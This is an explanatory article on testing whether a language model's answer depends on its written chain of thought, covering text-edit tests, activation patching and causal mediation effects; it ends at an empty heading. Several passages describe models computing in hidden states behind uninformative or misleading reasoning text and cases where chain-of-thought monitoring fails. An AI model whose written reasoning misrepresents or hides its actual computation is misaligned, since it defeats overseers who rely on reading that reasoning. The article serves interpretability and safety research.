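# Measuring whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning: causal mediation and hidden-state interventions beside text edits

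## Text edits, hidden states and the question each can answer

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a large language model writes before its final answer. Models tend to answer hard questions more accurately when they write one. Because the text is in ordinary language, people also read it to learn how the model reached its answer, and AI companies monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Both uses rely on the answer depending on the text. It may not, because a model can reach an answer another way and write a plausible derivation alongside it.

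Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning in two ways. The older way is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. The newer way is to keep the text unchanged and replace the vectors the model computed while processing it. An answer can depend on those vectors and hardly at all on the wording.

### How a transformer writes and rereads its reasoning

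Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ M(*S*ₖ)

where *S*₀ is the user's question, M is one run of the model and ⊕ means "append". The reasoning tokens come out of this loop first and the answer tokens after them, by exactly the same procedure.

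During a run, the model holds a vector for each token position and updates it at every layer. The vector at one position and one layer is called a hidden state. In DeepSeek V3, a large open model, each hidden state is a list of about 7,000 numbers, and there are about 60 layers. At the start of the first layer, the state encodes little more than the token itself. Information from earlier positions comes in through attention. At each layer, the model compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each earlier position, and the better the match, the more of that position's "value" vector it mixes into the current state. Attention can't draw on later positions, so the state at a reasoning token can hold information from the question and from earlier reasoning, and the position where the answer appears can draw on the question and the reasoning.

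At the answer position, the model can use the written reasoning only through hidden states. If the reasoning contains the number 12, that number affects the answer through the hidden states at its position and at later positions, and the question also influences all of those states.

A hidden state deep inside the reasoning can hold the result of a calculation on the question that no reasoning token mentions. This is consistent with a point that Levy and colleagues stress, that only the tokens persist from one run to the next. In principle, the model could discard every hidden state after each token and rebuild it exactly from the text. (In practice, it stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.) The text includes the question, so the rebuilt state will hold the same result every time.

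A state at layer 20 can feed only layers 21 and up at later positions, so a chain of dependent steps that stays inside the hidden states cannot have more steps than the model has layers. Silent computation lets the model do more work in parallel, but it does not lengthen this chain. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a long enough series of steps has to pass through the written tokens at some point.

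### The text-edit tests

The standard edits come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested four of them on a 175-billion-parameter model using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

- **Early answering:** they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
- **Adding mistakes:** they had another model put an error into one sentence, then let the tested model carry on reasoning from there.
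- **Paraphrasing:** they had the opening of the reasoning reworded, to see whether the model's accuracy hung on particular phrasing.
- **Filler tokens:** they replaced the whole text with dots, to see whether extra positions help by themselves.

The results varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, having the full reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. Paraphrasing left accuracy about the same, and dots did not improve it. The model can also depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet cuts and mistakes changed the answer more often than on any task except AQuA.

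These tests are still in use. For example, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replace the whole CoT with a single "..." and score the original CoT as faithful if the answer changes and unfaithful if it doesn't.

### What an edit leaves untouched

Some shorthand makes the gap easier to see. Let Q be the question, T the reasoning text, H the hidden states at the reasoning positions and A the answer. The model computes H from the question and the text together, and the answer from the question and H:

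H = f(Q, T)  and  A = g(Q, H)

A text edit replaces T with some other text T′ and lets the model recompute everything after it. The new answer is g(Q, f(Q, T′)). The question Q can affect this answer both directly and through the recomputed states f(Q, T′), whatever the new words are. The edit changes the words but still lets the model store any information about the question at the positions that remain.

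Experimenters can instead keep Q and T but replace the hidden states with those from a second run, in which the same text followed a different question Q′. The answer is then g(Q, f(Q′, T)). Researchers call this activation patching. The text T and the states H are thus different mediators, and which parts of the question's effect on the answer count as "direct" and "indirect" depends on which mediator a study uses.

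In a made-up example, a model is asked how much change Ann gets if she buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. The model writes "The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars" and answers 8. In a second run, Ann pays with a 50-dollar note. The model writes the same reasoning sentence, word for word, and answers 38.

| | Question | Written cost | States at the reasoning sentence | Answer if it depends on what changed |
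|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20-dollar note | 12 | the run's own | 8 (unchanged) |
| Text edit | 20-dollar note | 15 | recomputed from this question and the written 15 | 5 |
| State replacement | 20-dollar note | 12 | taken from the 50-dollar run | 38 |

If the text edit yields 5, the model used the written number. If it yields 8, the model didn't use that number, but the test doesn't show how it reached the answer. The model may have recalculated the whole sum from the question at the answer position. Or the states at the edited sentence may have already held the right result, calculated from the question even though the text was wrong. State replacement can provide evidence about this second possibility. A shift towards 38 would mean that the model had already taken the 50-dollar note into account at positions whose words do not mention it. This inference depends on both runs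 containing the same words. If the second run had said 15, its states would also have carried that different word.

Real models show both outcomes of the text edit. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model to multiply by writing out the digit-by-digit method, then changed single numbers in its working. In 8493 × 7, they changed a carry of 2 to a 4, and the model then wrote 59471, the result implied by the false carry, instead of 59451. In 7967 × 1000, they changed a carry of 0 to a 9. The next digit followed the edit, but the result of the step did not change. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which the model seems to copy the number when multiplying by 1, without using the written digits.

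The clearest evidence about hidden states comes from giving models meaningless filler, such as dots, in place of written reasoning. The 2023 finding that dots do not help no longer holds. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that filler tokens can match a chain of thought on certain tasks, though only in models trained specially to use them. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that ordinary recent models benefit too. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition maths problems without written reasoning, adding a meaningless run of counting before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks found a much larger gain in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), where filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

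Better accuracy with filler text does not by itself prove that the model is working on the question at the filler positions. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) stopped those positions from attending to anything before them, and in one setting, multiplication without worked examples in the prompt, the gain remained. The filler positions had no access to the question there, so computation specific to the question at those positions cannot explain the gain.

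Brauer and colleagues went further and swapped the states between paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?". The questions in each of the 500 pairs had the same number to add but a different fact to recall, and the same 100 dots followed every question. The researchers copied only the stored keys and values at the dots from one run into the other. The answer to the question they copied from rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer outright in 13% of cases. Because the dots were identical in both runs, comparing the texts could not have revealed this effect.

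The effect is also localized. For questions that need two facts, the states at the 12 dot positions where one of the facts was readable accounted for 93% of the shift for that fact, and the other 41 positions for very little.

It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary reasoning text. Only a minority of transplants produced a complete swap, and on the systems of equations they more often spoiled the answer than replaced it with the other question's. Dots are also an extreme case, since the model has nowhere to write its intermediate results. When the same model did write out its steps, each intermediate value appeared in the hidden states just before the position where the model wrote it, as one would expect if the text and hidden states changed together. The experiment shows that a model can store question-specific work in its hidden states while writing uninformative text, but it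 doesn't measure how often a model does this when the text is informative.

### Dependence is not faithfulness

Three questions are easily confused: whether the answer depends on the words of the written reasoning, whether it depends on the hidden states at the positions of those words, and whether the words correctly describe how the model computed the answer. Reasoning that meets the third condition is usually called faithful. Text edits and state replacements both measure dependence. The later paper *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* accordingly treats the measure that Lanham and colleagues proposed as a measure of dependence, used as a proxy for faithfulness.

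The proxy can fail in either direction. Reasoning can be faithful even when the answer does not depend on it. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes this case as a fork, in which an earlier computation inside the model produces both the text and the answer. The text reports that computation accurately, but the answer does not depend on the text. This is likely when the question is easy. Suppose someone takes control of your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets you finish a sentence about the language of Paris. If you say "French", a text-edit test would count that as unfaithful, though you don't seem to have done anything wrong.

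The same thing probably explains part of an alarming result. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of their eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. They suspected that the larger model could often answer confidently without the reasoning. If so, much of the fall in "faithfulness" with size would come from the questions being easier for the larger model.

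The opposite failure is an answer that depends on every word of a misleading text. Levy and colleagues give an example with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each term is computed from all the terms before it. A program computes the sequence but writes each number with 10 added (11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52), then subtracts the 10 before each new step. Changing any earlier number changes the final result, so dependence is complete, but a reader who takes the numbers at face value will be wrong about what the program is doing. Even without the added 10, the list of results omits how the program got from one to the next. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives some support for this worry in real models. It reports monitoring failures in four language models, in cases where interventions had shown that the model needed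 its reasoning to reach the answer.

Researchers disagree about how much a CoT can leave out before it counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava object to tests that count a CoT as unfaithful because it doesn't mention a hint planted in the prompt. A transformer's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any account of it in prose will leave something out. In their view, omitting the hint makes a CoT incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful.

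Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning to check the text against. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using CoT treated it as a way of interpreting the model. They called for "causal validation methods", including activation patching, to tie explanations to what happens inside the model. They proposed finding the hidden states that belong to each reasoning step, then swapping or deleting them and measuring the effect on the answer.

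Text edits have two limitations. Edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's reaction to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Models also seem to have redundant routes to the same conclusion, so when an edit blocks one, another can take over. Intervening on hidden states does not remove this second problem. Barez and colleagues distinguish a "causal" CoT, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one, whose words match the model's computation. They accept that patching hidden states can show which steps mattered without showing that the CoT is faithful.

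A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) points out that the model may have already copied the relevant information from the reasoning to other positions at a layer before the patched one.

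## Direct and indirect effects with written reasoning as the mediator

Statisticians developed causal mediation analysis in epidemiology and the social sciences, long before anyone applied it to language models, to separate the routes by which a cause acts. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) explains it with a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on their illness. The drug therefore acts both directly and through the aspirin, and a trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures only the combined effect. With a language model, the question corresponds to the drug, the written reasoning to the aspirin, and the answer to the patient's recovery.

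### Total, direct and indirect effects

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that comparing treated and untreated patients who took the same amount of aspirin can give a biased estimate of the drug's direct effect. Patients who take more aspirin may differ in other ways that also affect their recovery. Randomizing the drug does not solve the problem, even if every patient gets both the drug and the placebo in turn. Robins and Greenland also introduced the pure direct effect, as Robins and Richardson (2010) call it in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. This is the effect the drug would have had if something had blocked its influence on the intermediate variable, here aspirin use.

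Pearl generalized this idea and added a matching indirect effect. Let X be 1 with the drug and 0 without it. M(x) is the aspirin dose a patient takes when X = x, and Y(x, m) is the patient's outcome with drug status x and aspirin dose m. E is the average over patients.

| Effect | Formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | Patients get the drug and take whatever aspirin they then want |
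| Controlled direct | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] | Patients get the drug, while everyone takes the same dose m |
| Natural direct | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] | Patients get the drug, but each takes only the aspirin they would have taken without it |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | Patients get no drug, but each takes the aspirin they would have taken with it |

The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking the drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug this patient takes no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero. There is no controlled indirect effect, because there is no variable we could hold constant to block the direct path.

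One might expect the natural direct and indirect effects to add up to the total. Pearl proved that in general they obey a different rule:

total effect = natural direct effect − natural indirect effect of the reverse change

The reverse change goes from drug to no drug. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In other models, the drug may work better or worse depending on the aspirin, and the sum can be far from the total effect.

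Natural effects are hard to measure in people. To learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment, a doctor would have to treat that patient, who would then no longer be untreated. According to Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, this obstacle led researchers to abandon natural effects for nine years. A language model doesn't pose the same difficulty, because an experimenter can run it on two questions and paste the reasoning from the second run after the first question. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, note that with neural networks in general, one can produce the output for the same input under any intervention.

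### Crossing two questions with two pieces of reasoning

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied these definitions to chains of thought. They write X₀ for the original question, X₁ for an altered one, and R₀ and R₁ for the corresponding reasoning. In one of their examples, X₀ is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. R₀ is that Poseidon is a god of the sea and Vulcan a god of fire, which points to "no". X₁ replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and R₁ is that both are sea gods, which points to "yes".

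Crossing the questions with the reasoning gives four outcomes. Y₀₁, for instance, is the model's answer to the question about Vulcan after the reasoning about Neptune, and Y₁₀ is its answer to the question about Neptune after the reasoning about Vulcan. If each Y stands for the probability that the model gives the original answer, "no", then:

- direct effect = Y₀₀ − Y₁₀
- indirect effect = Y₀₀ − Y₀₁
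- total effect = Y₀₀ − Y₁₁

These are Pearl's natural effects with the signs reversed, because altering the question should make the original answer less likely.

Two made-up models show how to read the numbers.

| | Y₀₀ | Y₁₀ | Y₀₁ | Y₁₁ | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with separate contributions | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Model with a backup path | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

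For the model with separate contributions, the effects add up (0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8). Altering the reasoning lowers the probability of the original answer three times as much as altering the question does, so it makes sense to call the reasoning the main route.

The model with a backup path responds just as strongly when both things change, but hardly at all when only one does. As long as either the question or the reasoning still supports "no", the model will probably say "no". The direct and indirect effects come to 0.2 between them, which leaves 0.6 of the total unexplained. That remainder is an interaction, and its size is

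Y₁₀ + Y₀₁ − Y₀₀ − Y₁₁ = 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.6

The same expression equals zero for the other model. Apart from its sign, the expression is the "mediated interaction" in the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's four-part breakdown of the total effect. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out this breakdown.

### Why a low indirect effect is ambiguous

An experimenter can also measure the indirect effect by keeping the altered question, X₁, fixed and changing the reasoning from R₀ to R₁. The effect is then Y₁₀ − Y₁₁. For the model with separate contributions, this is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, the same as before. For the model with a backup path, it is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, seven times the figure from the original question. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* calls this version the "total natural indirect effect". It always equals the total effect minus the natural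 direct effect.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Pearl distinguishes the part of an effect that mediation can explain by itself from the part owed to mediation, which would disappear if the mediator stopped responding to the treatment. In his example, a training programme also leads students to do more homework. The programme raises the share of students who pass an exam by 46 percentage points. The extra homework alone, without the programme, would account for only 7% of that rise, but 30.4% of the rise would disappear if students enrolled and did no more homework than before, because homework helps more when combined with the training. The gap is wider for the model with a backup path, where the change in reasoning explains one-eighth of the total effect by itself, but seven-eighths of the effect depends on it.

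In the extreme case, both effects are zero but the total effect is not. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack the disease together. Neither works without the other.

A low indirect effect, measured with the original question in place, doesn't show that a model ignores its reasoning. A model that did ignore it would have Y₀₀ = Y₀₁ = 0.9 and Y₁₀ = Y₁₁ = 0.1, giving an indirect effect of zero and a direct effect of 0.8. When one path backs up the other, the direct effect is low too. If both effects are low, a high total effect points to redundancy, while a low total effect means that the model barely reacted to the altered question, perhaps because the question still had the same answer. A study cannot separate these cases if it reports only Y₀₀ − Y₀₁ or leaves out Y₁₁.

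When the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs, dividing the mediated effect by the total effect doesn't give a meaningful share that passes through the reasoning. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows this for AI agents, which reach a decision through a series of steps. In one worked example, a step has a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, so its total effect is +0.30 and its "share mediated" is 133%. Ranking steps by this share would put this step above one that acts entirely through later steps, whose share is 100%. Mahale had planned to use such a ranking in an experiment, but now leaves out steps with opposing effects and reports how many there are.

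### Paul and colleagues' measurements on twelve models

Paul and colleagues ran the first large study to treat written reasoning as a mediator in this way. They tested twelve language models on StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions like the one about Poseidon; GSM8K, which has school-level maths word problems; and Causal Understanding, which asks about causes.

They had GPT-4 write the altered questions from instructions and a few examples. Since models can be sensitive to the wording of a prompt, they wrote several versions of the instructions and picked one at random each time. They then removed bad questions by hand. To get the reasoning for each question, they prompted a model with a short description of the task and the phrase "Let's think step by step".

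The study reports "natural" and "controlled" effects, but not in Pearl's sense of the words. For a natural effect, the tested model wrote the reasoning itself. Paul and colleagues thought that only models with more than 100 billion parameters could do this well enough. For a controlled effect, GPT-4 wrote the reasoning and the tested model only had to answer. Their "controlled indirect effect" is therefore an indirect effect measured with GPT-4's reasoning, and is unrelated to the quantity of the same name that Pearl showed could not exist.

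The outcome was accuracy. The indirect effect is the number of percentage points by which accuracy falls when altered reasoning replaces the original, and the direct effect is the fall when the altered question replaces the original one. The natural effects for the two largest models were:

| Task | Model | Accuracy with CoT (%) | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | ChatGPT | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
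| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.01 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.01 | 30.01 |
| Causal Understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Causal Understanding | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48 |

OpenAI has replaced both models several times since, so the table is of use mainly for what it shows about the method.

Paul and colleagues' headline finding was that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. They took this as a sign that models do not use their reasoning reliably. The 30% figure matches the average of GPT-4's three indirect effects in the table, so it may be an average fall in accuracy rather than the share of answers that changed.

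The maths results suggest that a low indirect effect can also come from a model checking its reasoning against the question, which users would want it to do. Altering the reasoning lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 points and GPT-4's by only 21. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to treat the altered steps as wrong and continue with correct ones, so its smaller drop is weak evidence that it is less faithful than ChatGPT. GPT-4 still had the question and was good enough at maths to recover the answer. This resembles the model with a backup path, although GPT-4's direct effect of 30 points shows that the question also mattered with the original reasoning in place.

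The controlled effects varied widely among the smaller models. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 points and a direct effect of 8.5. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a version trained further on human feedback, had an indirect effect of 1.4 and a direct effect of 36.7, as one would expect from a model that mostly ignores the reasoning and answers the question on its own. Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage faithful reasoning, but their results don't support this as a general rule. Stable Vicuna-13B, which they put in the same category, had an indirect effect of 45.1 on GSM8K and a direct effect of 2.4, and ChatGPT's figures were 57.8 and 16.6.

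The indirect effect also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. On StrategyQA, replacing a model's own reasoning with GPT-4's lowered ChatGPT's indirect effect from 15.3 points to 2.6 but raised Llama-2-70B's from 12.1 to 24.1. Using another model's reasoning lets researchers compare many models on the same texts, but it does not measure how much a model depends on the reasoning it would have written itself.

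On Causal Understanding, nearly all the controlled effects were small in both directions. Paul and colleagues point out that the smaller models were close to guessing on this task, so there was little accuracy to lose. The reasoning was also poor. When they checked GPT-4's chains by hand, they judged only 65% correct on this task, compared with 94% on StrategyQA and 82% on GSM8K.

The indirect and direct effects use only Y₀₀, Y₀₁ and Y₁₀, so they don't show why both are low when that happens. For example, Stable Vicuna's controlled effects on StrategyQA were 3.5 and 2.5. Either a backup path or near-random answers would produce such numbers. Comparing Y₀₀ with Y₁₁ would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

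Paul and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps to reach a correct answer. This is closer to whether the answer depends on the reasoning than to whether the reasoning accurately describes the model's computation. They acknowledge that their measure does not examine the model's internal process. They also used altered reasoning in a method called FRODO, which trains smaller models to follow the reasoning they write.

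### Unnatural inputs, chance and accuracy

Hidden common causes are one of the main difficulties in studying people, but experiments on a model can rule them out. A student's ability, for example, may influence both homework and exam results, so someone analysing school records has to find and adjust for every such common cause. An experimenter who pastes in a model's reasoning chooses the text, so no hidden factor can influence both the reasoning and the answer.

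The combination behind Y₀₁ is unnatural, as edited reasoning often is, because a model asked about Vulcan would almost never write three sentences about Neptune. Mahale faces the same problem in measuring an agent's direct effects, which requires changing one step while holding later steps fixed. In a simulated example, the later step copies the earlier one 90% of the time, so after the earlier step changes, the agent would have produced the forced continuation only 10% of the time. Mahale recommends reporting this probability and treating the estimate as a rough bound when the probability is low. The same check is possible for written reasoning, because a language model assigns a probability to any text, including R₁ after X₀.

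A model that picks its tokens at random may write different reasoning and give a different answer each time, so comparing single runs mixes the effect of the intervention with random variation. Mahale simulated a four-step process in which one step decided the outcome and another had no influence on it. When later steps drew new random numbers after each intervention, both steps had exactly the same total effect, because redrawing the irrelevant step also redrew the decisive one. Reusing the original random numbers reduced the irrelevant step's effect to zero. But on about one run in ten, the decisive step's effect was also exactly zero, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancelled out. A zero effect on a single run is therefore weak evidence that a step had no influence.

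Runs of the same prompt can differ even when random sampling is turned off. Mahale cites a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a model always chose its most probable token but still produced 80 different completions in 1,000 runs of one prompt. The completions differed because the system processed requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changed the arithmetic. In a study of reasoning, it helps to record the probability of the answer instead of a single sampled answer, and to average over several chains for each question.

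Accuracy is a coarse outcome because it doesn't change when a model moves from one wrong answer to another. If altered reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, the effect counts as negative; Llama-2-7B-Chat had an indirect effect of −2.3 on Causal Understanding. On yes/no questions, R₁ may lead to the same answer as R₀, so a model could follow R₁ completely without any change in accuracy.

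Accuracy also limits the size of the effect, since a model that solves only 30% of a set of problems can't lose more than 30 points. Paul and colleagues also found that the indirect effect falls as maths problems get longer. For Llama-3-70B, it was about 67 points on problems with two reasoning steps, 37.5 with six and zero with seven. They conclude that longer reasoning is less faithful, but part of the decline could come from lower accuracy, since models usually solve fewer of the longer problems.

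### From written reasoning to hidden states

Vig and colleagues had applied mediation analysis to the internal components of a network four years earlier. They studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2, using prompts such as "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a "he"-to-"she" ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They define the total effect of this change in the input as the proportional increase in the ratio, which is about 92.6.

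They then used a single neuron, one number within a hidden state, as the mediator. To measure its indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it would have had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word and held the neuron at its old value. They did the same with attention heads, the units in each layer that separately control which earlier positions the model draws information from. Most of the effect came from a small part of the network, and some components amplified one another. The direct and indirect effects still added up to roughly the total, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear. This is not guaranteed to hold for other tasks or for mediators as large as a whole chain of thought.

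This procedure is a form of activation patching, and *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses the two names for the same method. Its authors gave the model Gemma 2 27B lists of examples from which it had to infer a rule, such as naming the capital of the country that a city belongs to. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to the one suggested by a second prompt, both before and after patching:

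effect of the patch = (preference before − preference after) / preference before

The numerator is a natural indirect effect, with the original prompt as the baseline. Patching one small group of heads from a prompt about universities and telephone codes into a prompt about cities and capitals made the capital of the second prompt's country the model's first choice more than 40% of the time.

Patching measures an indirect effect, so redundancy can make the measured effect misleadingly low here too. Patching in the other direction, from the original run into the altered one, provides the second baseline.

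Using hidden states instead of written reasoning as the mediator also changes which effects count as direct. A question can influence the answer by changing the words of the reasoning, by changing the hidden states at the reasoning tokens without changing the words, or through the model's attention to the question when it answers. If the text is the mediator, only the first route is indirect. So when Paul and colleagues pasted R₁ after X₀, anything the model computed from X₀ at the reasoning tokens contributed to the direct effect. If the hidden states are the mediator, the second route is also indirect, and only the third is direct.

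The two measurements can differ greatly. In the example of Ann and her pens, R₀ and R₁ are the same text, so Y₀₁ equals Y₀₀ and the indirect effect through the text is zero by definition. The indirect effect through the hidden states could still be large.

In Pearl's framework, an effect that travels along only some of the available routes is called a path-specific effect. To compute one, an experimenter gives each part of the system the original value of some inputs and the changed value of others. The state replacement in Ann's example does this, so it isolates the influence that reaches the answer through the hidden states rather than the words. Pearl found that some path-specific effects cannot be recovered from data on people, even without hidden common causes, but an experimenter can measure this one directly in a transformer.

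## Replacing the hidden states of reasoning tokens

Anyone who patches hidden states has to choose which states to replace, where the replacements come from and how to score the change in the answer. A poor choice can make the answer seem independent of reasoning that it depends on. Studies of reasoning tokens have made these choices differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

### From two prompts to a patched run

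In the example of Ann and her pens, where only the banknote differs between the two questions, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the 50-dollar question, followed by the sentence "The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars". Save the hidden states at every token of that sentence and at every layer.
2. Run the model on the 20-dollar question, followed by the same sentence. Record the probabilities of the answers 8 and 38.
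3. Repeat the 20-dollar run, but after layer 15, for example, overwrite the states at the sentence with the saved ones from the same layer. Let the model compute the remaining layers as usual.
4. Compare the new probabilities with those from step 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers and positions.

The layer determines what the patch can affect. At the start of the first layer, a state holds little more than the token itself, so replacing it there is much like editing the text. Replacing a reasoning state after the last layer can't change the answer, because no attention step remains to carry the replacement to the answer position. A patch at a layer in between changes what attention can carry to the answer position in later layers, but not what it already carried there in earlier ones.

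A patch can reveal only information that differs between the two runs. In Ann's case, it can locate the value of the banknote but not the cost of the pens, which is 12 in both runs, even if the answer depends on that cost.

The experimenter can also replace less than a whole state, such as the output of a single attention head. Path patching narrows the intervention further by letting the replacement reach only one chosen component, while the rest of the model still receives the original. This can show whether one head influences the answer directly or through another head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with whole states and then narrowing down.

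### Removing information and restoring it

Patching can go in two directions. Suppose a "clean" run gives the right answer and a "corrupted" run, with an altered prompt, does not. Copying corrupted states into the clean run, often called noising, removes information and shows whether the model needed it to answer correctly. Copying clean states into the corrupted run, often called denoising, restores information and shows whether it is enough to recover the right answer.

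The two directions can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates, and their point carries over to a model that can draw on both the question and its reasoning:

| How the model gets the answer | Removing the reasoning states | Restoring the reasoning states |
|---|---|---|
| Either the question or the reasoning is enough | No change | Right answer returns |
| It needs both | Right answer is lost | No change |

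Removing information alone will miss reasoning the model used if it can get the same information elsewhere, while reasoning that affects the answer only in combination with the question will be missed by an experimenter who only restores information.

Patching a hidden state can restore the answer even if other parts of the model did some of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its saved value already depends on the head's output. Similarly, patching a state near the end of a chain of thought may restore the answer because that state holds a result the model computed much earlier.

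### Aligning runs of different lengths

Ann's two runs contain the same reasoning sentence, so each hidden state in one run's reasoning has an obvious counterpart in the other. If one run contains no reasoning, the other run's reasoning tokens have no counterparts, and the experimenter has to invent a rule for choosing replacement states.

One rule is to copy states by token number, so that the 60th token in one run receives the state of the 60th token in the other, though the two tokens may be unrelated. Another is to copy everything into a single position. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) had both runs use the phrase "The answer is". They copied each attention head's output at each reasoning token, one at a time, to the position right after that phrase in a run without reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought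 Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a similar rule but copies whole hidden states instead of the outputs of individual heads.

Copying into a single position shows what the reasoning states contain, but not whether the model would have used that information in its original position. Dura and colleagues also found that some of the benefit of copying came from something other than the problem's own numbers. They tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 32 maths word problems. Copying one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but copying a selected group of heads together moved the model's output towards what it would have been with reasoning. Random vectors did not have this effect. Head outputs from reasoning about a different question also helped, though less, perhaps because they carried a general signal to calculate.

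A third option is to avoid the mismatch by putting the same response after two different prompts, as in Ann's example.

### Choosing what to measure

Models give every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then convert the scores to probabilities. Many components can each add a little to a logit. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the token's starting probability.

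They prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. This cancels out anything that raises both logits equally. It can still mislead, because a corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model will then lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately guards against this. The log-probability of the right answer avoids the problem, but it rises little once that answer's probability is close to 1.

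To compare questions, researchers often divide the change by the largest change they could expect:

share recovered = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Dura and colleagues apply this formula to the margin between the right answer and the strongest alternative. If the margin is 4 with reasoning, −1 without it and 1.5 after the patch, the share recovered is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. When reasoning barely changes the margin, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little.

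### The CoT Mediation Index

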